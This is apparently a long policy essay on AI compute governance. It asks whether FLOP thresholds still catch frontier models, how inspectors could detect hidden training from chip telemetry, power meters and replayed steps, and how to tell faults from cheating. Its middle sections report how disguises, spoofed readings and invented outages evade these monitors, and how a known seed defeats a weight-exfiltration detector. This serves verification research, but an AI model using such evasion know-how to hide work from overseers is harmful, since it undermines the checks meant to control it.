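Inspectors inside a developer need an agreed rule for what happens after they find something. At Votkinsk this was fairly simple, because the treaty banned the SS-20 and one in a truck would have been a violation. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which no law forbids. Based on the study and Anthropic's own safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish replied to the study by promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis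 of where it stood. The evaluators could say that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, but the company would decide whether it had and what to do next.

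## Does training compute still mark the runs that matter?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, so most of the 2026 releases from one of the world's leading developers fell below it.

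Supporters of a compute threshold predict that the most capable models will be among those that took the most compute, so a regulator who sorts models by FLOP and starts at the top should reach the important ones first. Critics predict that better algorithms and reinforcement learning will let capable models fall below any fixed number. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in January 2025 that American, European, British and Chinese lawmakers were all assuming that ever larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that spend more compute on reasoning. At the time nobody could test the warning against a leading developer's own figures, because developers keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concedes that publishing even these figures puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

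### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. "Most" could mean 55% of them or 95%, and "considerably less" could mean half of 10²⁶ or a hundredth of it. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Counting only pretraining therefore does not explain why the models are below 10²⁶.

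The disclosure also omits the number format. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips work about twice as fast. In the same running time, a set of Rubin chips could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit or 1.3 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit, and only the 8-bit total would exceed California's threshold.

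Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), leaked drafts of an Anthropic announcement described Mythos as larger than the Opus models and very expensive to run. This is consistent with Nesov's guess about Mythos, since larger models normally take more compute to train, but the drafts gave no FLOP figure. If Nesov is right, Anthropic's strongest models still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and those below it are somewhat less capable.

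Nesov earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, or roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and now guesses about half that hardware. McCandlish says outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute. This is a problem for Erben and colleagues' proposal to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, because an honest but efficient developer would appear to have under-reported.

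California's law reduces the problem a little. One training run above 10²⁶ brings a company under the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the company must publish a report before release only for models above that threshold.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's article gives each model's pretraining loss and its score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's account, and IT之家 reports the same figures, slightly rounded.

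| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only within one company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained about ten points with no change in loss.

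The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Any other measure that stops at the end of pretraining, such as parameter count or pretraining FLOP, also leaves it out.

The FLOP thresholds in force do better in principle because they count reinforcement learning, but in practice that depends on how much compute reinforcement learning takes. If pretraining took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning added 5 × 10²⁴, the total would rise by a tenth while the model's ability rose by a generation. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, the total would double and begin to reflect the change in ability. OpenAI has not published how it divided compute between the two stages for o1 or o3.

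OpenAI's loss series looks rather like the development that Erben and colleagues thought would defeat compute thresholds, in which companies stop training larger base models and improve existing ones with little compute. As thezvi observes, the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 was the only clear exception. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the later training used little compute.

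The broader trend is consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Besides the uneven test configurations, the AECI has another weakness. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, most benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal and have few links to the public data, so its scores don't line up with Epoch's. Neither weakness explains the jump from GPT-4o to o3, since both models are OpenAI's.

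Pretraining then regained importance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

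More compute and better algorithms both lower loss, so a falling loss alone cannot show which caused it. The evidence is better for Anthropic, whose loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 while most of its models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP. METR, which saw the company's internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speed-up.

### How fast a fixed line ages

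Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A developer who needs C operations to reach some capability today would then need C ÷ 6 in a year's time and C ÷ 36 in two. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, and H100s that achieve half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s to finish in 90 days | Highest threshold the run reaches |
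|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,900 | California's, 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | The EU's, 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 | The draft treaty's ban, 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 | The draft treaty's monitoring line, 10²² |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it closes a tenfold gap between two thresholds in about 15 months. At threefold a year, it would take about 25 months. Both periods are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 13 months after its signing. At the sixfold rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing needs about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by then.

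Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate is a poor guide to how quickly training requirements fall, because it tracks the price of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models. The sixfold figure is also limited, since it predates the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. McCandlish expects progress to quicken further as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家.

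The third column matters more for a treaty than for domestic law. By Scher and colleagues' estimates of what intelligence agencies can find, a capability that only a conspicuous data centre can produce this year could be produced three years from now in one that agencies would struggle to find.

backslashN draws the same worry from Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner, and publishing the algorithms helps whoever owns them. Another participant in the discussion concludes that a pause could not last as long as the plan's supporters hope.

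Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's better pretraining methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5 today, and more to match Fable 5.2. That answers the claim that the danger has already arrived, but the trend in the table would still put the compute needed for a Fable 5 below 10²⁵ FLOP about 23 months after the model's release, in spring 2028.

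### Where compute still binds

Compute still matters as algorithms improve, because a developer can also run a better algorithm on more chips. Each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute that the last one needed, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* A developer that wants to surpass all others therefore still needs a very large run. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed by at least six weeks, to take roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would pass California's threshold before using a tenth of its compute.

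So a threshold still works for the single largest run of each generation. It works much less well for the models just behind, because of the multiplicative relation between compute and ability. If a tenfold cut in compute lowers a model's ability by one or two steps, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute is weaker but may still be able to break into a corporate network. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms would make up for the tenfold gap in about 15 months.

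Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but most of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's accounts support this. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At the 2024 estimate of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, little more than 1% of that spending. The price per operation has probably fallen since 2024, which would make the share even smaller.

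This is a reason to measure a company's compute as a whole. Westover and Sheffield want to slow AI development by limiting all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, whatever the size of any single run. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety work and for serving outside users.

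### A lower threshold

A legislature could also keep the FLOP threshold but lower it. Anthropic (2026) proposed this in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. The framework also says that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

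The annual review is the most important part. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when the law passes would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the first review, still above the threshold, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the second, below it. The agency would therefore have to lower the threshold at the first review, before any model with that capability had fallen below it, and defend the change to companies that could fairly say nothing had gone wrong yet.

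Anthropic's proposal has some credibility because a company rarely argues for a rule that it expects to burden it more than most of its competitors. IT之家 also reports McCandlish's complaint that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. That is weaker evidence, since the agents involved belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish admits that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

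The remaining defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to screen for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Erben and colleagues, who make this case, called training compute the best proxy available before deployment. But the first challenge they listed was the weakening link between pretraining compute and capability, and they acknowledged that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

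The disclosure weakens this defence. The screen doesn't need to catch small models, but it is meant to catch frontier models, and some of the Claude models under 10²⁶ were at the frontier. Had the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommended, most of this year's Claude models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. They also discussed setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, but this would do no better, since it would soon put the threshold at 1.5 × 10²⁶ if Nesov is right about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

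### How many models each line catches

The case for a high threshold rests on the regulator's workload, so the number of models above each line matters as much as their quality. The figures are poor. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' projections for 10²⁵ range from 25 to 2,007. A small office could manage 25 models but could hardly read the notices for 2,007. For 10²⁶, the best recent evidence is Anthropic's statement that "most" of the Claude models released this year fall below the line.

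Releases alone could overfill a list of 10 to 20. Anthropic released at least eight Claude models under separate names between April and November 2026, including Mythos Preview, three versions of Fable and the three 5.5 models. Three companies working at that pace would produce 24 models over the same period, not counting any from China.

But many of these names probably share a base model. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have a loss of 0.250, and Fable 5.1 has 0.248. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so Anthropic's eight names might be only three or four entries on its list. Erben and colleagues complain that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one, and how updates are classified can halve or double the count.

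Anthropic's condition on company size shortens the list more than a higher FLOP threshold would. It excludes the hundreds of smaller developers who account for the top of Erben and colleagues' range, and it still covers the efficient leading developer that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss. However, the framework would not cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue and a research budget below $1 billion, even if the start-up trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

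On current evidence, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high to be the only test of which models deserve attention, and 10²⁵ with a size condition is a reasonable screen for perhaps a year or two. Neither threshold is a good measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Figures that would settle it

Comparing how the leading models rank by training compute and by capability could largely resolve this dispute. The comparison would require each model's total FLOP, number format, split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and capability score under the same test configuration. One could then count how many of the 15 models with the most compute are also among the 15 with the highest scores. An overlap of 13 or 14 would show that compute still works as a screen, while an overlap of seven or eight would mean that a regulator relying on it was missing about half of the most capable models.

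Much of this information exists. According to uncutnews.ch, METR had access to Anthropic's figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, as well as benchmark results for unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The European Commission should hold more, because developers who cross 10²⁵ FLOP must send it their compute estimates. It could publish the number of models above each threshold, and the overlap between the two lists, without naming a company or revealing how any model was trained.

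The split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning would be the most useful single number. If reinforcement learning now takes at least as much compute as pretraining, the FLOP count reflects gains that loss doesn't measure, and the thresholds in force are sounder than the OpenAI series suggests. If it takes only a few per cent, a developer can keep improving a model for years with little change in the count.

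Watching for the first model under 10²⁵ FLOP that matches Fable 5 would also test how fast the threshold is ageing. If one appeared well before spring 2028, that would mean efficiency is improving faster than sixfold a year, or that Fable 5 took less compute than Nesov thinks. The test would need to correct for imitation, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs or borrows its proven methods needs less compute than a developer starting alone. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Under the Commission's rules, the compute that went into the leader's model does not count towards the follower's total.

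## Can anomalies and missed reports be told from ordinary faults?

As efficient developers fall below the FLOP thresholds, regulators will rely more on unexplained compute use and missed reports. Honest companies also produce both signals, because chips crash, cables fail and logging software breaks. Inspectors therefore need a test that can detect hidden training, and they need to know how often an honest data centre looks suspicious.

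### Recognising training by its power draw

Inference needs only a forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and then updates the parameters. These stages draw power in different patterns, which a classifier (a program that sorts power recordings into categories) can learn without access to code or data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data centre chip. The classifier caught 98.9% of the training and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of everything else. Over five rounds, they then tried to fool it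 with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round. It still did well against most disguises it had not seen, but when the evader could study its inner workings, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also relies on readings that pass through the operator's own software, so a dishonest operator could send false ones unless the hardware prevented it.

A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and their classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, and tested each kind on a classifier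 that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check for any work that differed from the declaration. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it read prompts, generated text and sat idle, then flagged whatever did not resemble those recordings. Over 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours, the check caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson disguised the training in several ways but did not adapt the disguises to this check.

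At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would raise more than 270,000 a day. A rate based on one alarm could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and a real operator would run far more kinds of work.

The check depends on good recordings of honest work. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, the alarm can stay on almost continuously while the chip does that work, so they will notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the check can classify training as normal and miss violations without any sign of trouble. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. They also need recordings from several days. In one trial, a check that used four minutes of text generation as its reference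 flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days.

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on these new recordings. The version trained to resist disguises labelled all the honest prompt reading as training. The other version mostly accepted it but missed one hidden run completely. A classifier's high accuracy in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on another laboratory's chips and software.

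### From one chip to a data centre

Inspectors are more likely to get a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates such a meter and presents a method that follows the rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, the method missed 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day it still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

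Some honest work has the same rhythm, including certain scientific programs and large batches of offline inference, and would set off the same alarm.

No test at data-centre scale exists. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building and plan to measure a real system, but do not yet have the hardware. The training part of their simulation comes from Ko and Zhu, who could not test it quantitatively because power measurements from whole data centres are proprietary.

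Power draw is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so a few energy-intensive operations can produce the same reading as many efficient ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured this effect on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and restrict how the operator uses the chips, the most work that could stay hidden falls to 5.9%. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 5.9% of full capacity is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every two weeks, enough to pass the EU's threshold in about 20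 days.

There is less evidence on network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise the traffic between chips training a model together, and caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on the link between a data centre and the outside world. This makes it harder to smuggle out the results of hidden work, but exposing the work directly would take further taps between the servers.

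### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating a few training steps. These steps can be reproduced, apart from small rounding differences, if the developer has saved the starting parameters and the data used. Inspectors cannot check a whole training run this way because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random parameters produce different but equally valid models.

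*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system built on this principle and tested on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The system records a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every step and replays a few steps chosen at random. On the 2-billion-parameter reference run, it slowed training by up to 19% and increased memory use by up to 11%. Both maximums exceed 10% of hardware cost, the level above which Cankaya expects companies and governments to reject a verification system.

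Even inference, which ought to be easier to repeat, can produce different words from the same question and random seed. Chips may add numbers in a different order the second time, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal choices the model makes. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, repeated answers from four open models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest responses. Their test was meant to detect a hacked server that hides pieces of the model in its answers, but an inspector checking declared inference would see the same mismatches.

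The study shows how easily repeated checks produce false alarms. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that labels individual words as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but did not fix how many dangerous words should trigger an alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to trigger at the first dangerous word, it flagged at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 responses. More generally, a test with a 2% false-alarm rate, applied to 250 independent honest responses, has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

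Their remedy is to keep a running score. The score starts at 1 and changes after every response. Suppose 10% of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 whenever it finds one and by 0.5 whenever it does not. On honest traffic the average multiplier is then:

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. If mismatches become much more common, the score climbs quickly. In the tests, this method raised no false alarms and caught every attacker who did not know the random seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses. On two of the four models, it almost always missed an attacker who did know the seed. The one-in-200 limit holds only while the questions, the model and the software stay like those used to set the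 honest rate.

### How often honest clusters fail

Large clusters fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions during training on about 32,000 chips at Meta, an average of 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of them, with memory faults the most common. The engineers could not classify seven, or 1%. At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If 1% of those also stayed unexplained, an honest operator would have nearly 300 such failures a year.

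Other companies' figures are broadly similar. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month. If that rate applied to individual chips, a fleet of 100,000 would lose between 67 and 167 a day, which would make the example of 100 missed reports a day realistic. Network links fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a rate of 0.057% a month at Alibaba, or about two failures a day among 100,000 links.

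Many faults leave no physical evidence for an inspector to examine. *Leto* (2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting the job on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting resolved 73% of failures. A company can show an inspector a burnt-out chip to explain a missing report, but if the fault was a crash that cleared on restart, it has only its own logs to show.

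Some faults slow chips down without stopping them, so a job takes longer than its declaration would suggest. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. Silent data corruption is worse for inspectors, because the chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. If inspectors repeated the faulty calculation, they would get a different result, just as they would if the company had lied about the work.

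At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. Crashes and freezes were much easier to explain. When the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. An honest operator should therefore be able to explain most sudden stops quickly, but may need several days to explain a wrong result.

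The direction of an anomaly also helps distinguish faults from hidden training, since most breakdowns make chips do less than the company declared, while hidden training makes them do more. A crash is a poor explanation for a missing report if the meter shows the chips that supposedly crashed drawing full power.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one check in 1,000 covers a real violation, and a test catches 90% of violations but raises a false alarm on 2% of honest checks. In 100,000 checks, the test catches 90 of the 100 violations and raises 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4%, are real.

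The low share is mostly due to the rarity of violations. If *r* is the share of checks that cover a violation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*r* × *d* ÷ (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Requiring two independent signals makes alarms much more reliable. Both signals appear in 81% of violations (0.9 × 0.9) but in only 0.04% of honest checks (0.02 × 0.02). That gives 81 real alarms and about 40 false ones, so 67% of alarms are real. But inspectors miss 19 of every 100 violations instead of 10.

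The same arithmetic applies to the measured results, if one check in 1,000 again covers a violation:

| Test | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, one signal | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| The example, two independent signals | 81% | 0.04% | 67% |
| Chip readings, ordinary training | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
| Chip readings, hardest disguise | 43% | 3.06% | 1% |
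| Simulated building meter, five minutes | 96% | 1% | 9% |
| Simulated building meter, one day, strongest disguise | 87% | 0.1% | 47% |

The day-long test does best because it accumulates evidence from many readings, with a score much like the one Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use. The table also suggests that lowering the false-alarm rate deserves more effort than raising the detection rate. In the first row, raising detection from 90% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while halving the false alarms would almost double it.

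Nobody knows how common violations would be. If one check in 50 covered a violation, nearly half of all single alarms would be real. If only one in 100,000 did, about 2% of the cases flagged by two independent signals would be real violations.

### Signals that fail together

The 67% figure assumes that false alarms on the two signals are independent. In a data centre they often are not. A power cut can interrupt a site's meter readings and stop its chips' attestation reports. A new kind of honest work that the company forgot to declare could cause false alarms from both a power meter and a network tap. A chip with failing memory may crash one day and give a wrong answer the next.

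If such shared causes set off both signals on 0.5% of honest checks, they would add about 500 false double alarms in 100,000 checks. The share of double alarms that are real would then drop from 67% to about 13%. The two signals would still look like separate evidence, and an inspector who assumed they were independent would be far too confident that a double alarm was real.

Two checks also detect less when they share a weakness. A disguise that hides a company's training from a power probe on the chip may also hide it from the meter on the building. Better pairs rely on different evidence, such as a power reading and a repeated calculation, or either of these and a report from an employee who has not heard about the alarm.

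Inspectors could measure how often two tests give false alarms together during a trial at sites they are watching closely. If the tests are independent and each has a 2% false-alarm rate, both should give a false alarm in about four of every 10,000 checks at honest sites. If both do so in 50, the false alarms have a common cause that the inspectors need to find before they rely on the two tests together.

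### Faults carry no label

Inspectors cannot tell from a correct alarm alone why something went wrong. Cankaya, whose low-trust design for the United States and China uses network taps and sealed computers, calls this the attribution problem. If a repeated calculation does not match the record, the cause could be deliberate cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. If inspectors accept every claim of a malfunction, cheats can always use that excuse and the checks stop deterring them. But treating every bug as a treaty violation leads to false accusations that soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

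Cankaya proposes testing the system before anyone relies on it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a fault budget, a rate of faults that each will tolerate before becoming suspicious. The budget also protects the inspected state, because someone could trigger faults on purpose to pass information to the other side, one bit at a time.

It is hard to set a fixed limit on daily failures. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a study in which the failure rate of a cluster of 16,000 chips varied up to sevenfold. At Meta's rate of 80 failures a day for 100,000 chips, a limit of 110 would cover ordinary variation if the failures were independent. An honest operator whose rate rose sevenfold would have 560 failures a day and look guilty. But if the limit were 560, a dishonest operator could invent 480 faults on a normal day without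 exceeding it.

The computing time that faults could hide matters more than the number of faults. A chip that is supposedly out of action for 72 minutes could secretly perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. It would take nearly 600,000 such false outages to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit a run.

An excuse that covers the whole cluster could hide far more compute. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed chip stops the entire job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 chips took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarts that long would keep the cluster idle for more than half the day. An operator who invented those pauses and used them for a secret run could perform up to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, though in practice it would lose much of the time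 switching between jobs. A fault budget should therefore count lost chip-hours and excuse them only if a power meter confirms that the chips were idle.

The other remedy is escalating disclosure, in which the operator reveals more only while the cause remains unclear. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends with a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves the steps open because they are partly political. An operator might first hand over a repair record and the fault log for one server. If these did not settle the matter, it would provide the power readings for the same hours, then let the sealed computers repeat the disputed work, and finally allow inspectors to examine the machine. An honest operator can end the process at any step by explaining the fault, without opening its other records.

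A list of known harmless faults would shorten many of these inquiries. Kimpson and colleagues point out that searches for gravitational waves already discard signals that match a catalogue of known instrument noise. A data centre could keep a similar catalogue, but an operator who knew its contents might try to make hidden training look like a listed fault.

### When cheating does not pay

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation. Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay secret. Such an adversary is deterred if:

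chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

The chance of detection depends on whether investigators reach the right conclusion. If two signals together catch 81% of violations, deterrence requires the loss from being caught to exceed about 1.2 times the gain from the violation. If the operator persuades investigators that half of those alarms were faults, the chance of being caught falls to about 40%, and the loss must exceed 2.5 times the gain. A good system for explaining faults can therefore deter as much as a better sensor.

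Penalties that also hit honest companies weaken deterrence. If every alarm carried the full penalty, an honest company checked once a week with a 2% false-alarm rate would be punished about once a year. The extra risk of punishment deters cheating, so the chance of detection in the formula should be the chance that a cheating company is punished minus the chance that an honest one is.

The condition also has limits. If a state believes that a secret model would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, no realistic penalty would outweigh the gain. A state that no longer minds being caught is not a covert adversary. A sensor will not prevent either state's attempt, but it can give other governments time to react.

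### What one alarm justifies

An alarm of the kind researchers have tested is enough alone to justify questioning a company, but not searching it. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying that the operator broke a rule. Searching after every alarm would be wasteful and unfair. In the example of 100,000 checks, there would be 2,088 searches. If each took six people a week, they would occupy about 240 inspectors for a year, and about 96% of the searches would be at honest companies.

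An operator's explanation of an alarm is evidence of whether the alarm is real. Suppose honest operators can document an innocent cause for 95% of their false alarms, while violators can fake a convincing one 30% of the time. About 100 false alarms and 63 violations would then remain unexplained, so the share of alarms that are real violations would rise from 4% to about 39%. Searching all 163 would take about 19 inspectors one year. A second independent signal could raise the share further before any inspector travelled.

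Inspectors can reasonably search the affected machines and their records at that stage, or when an operator refuses to answer. The search should not bring a penalty with it, since most unexplained cases would be innocent. The first question to the operator should come with an order to preserve the logs, power readings and saved parameters from the hours in doubt, because nobody can recount chip-hours later. An honest company loses little by complying, and a company that deletes these records after receiving the order gives inspectors a much better reason to search.

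## Will anyone act when a trigger fires?

An unexplained alarm leads to a search only if somebody orders one and the operator lets the inspectors in. Arms control inspectors have had the power to go beyond routine visits for decades, but governments have rarely used it.

### Romania asks, North Korea refuses

The IAEA's power of special inspection lets inspectors go beyond their routine rights. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, found only two cases on the public record in which anyone had invoked it.

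In the first case, Romania itself asked for the inspection. On 29 April 1992 its new government reported that scientists under the communist regime had secretly experimented with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, thanked Romania and informed the Security Council. The government had little to lose from the inspection, because it was exposing its predecessors.

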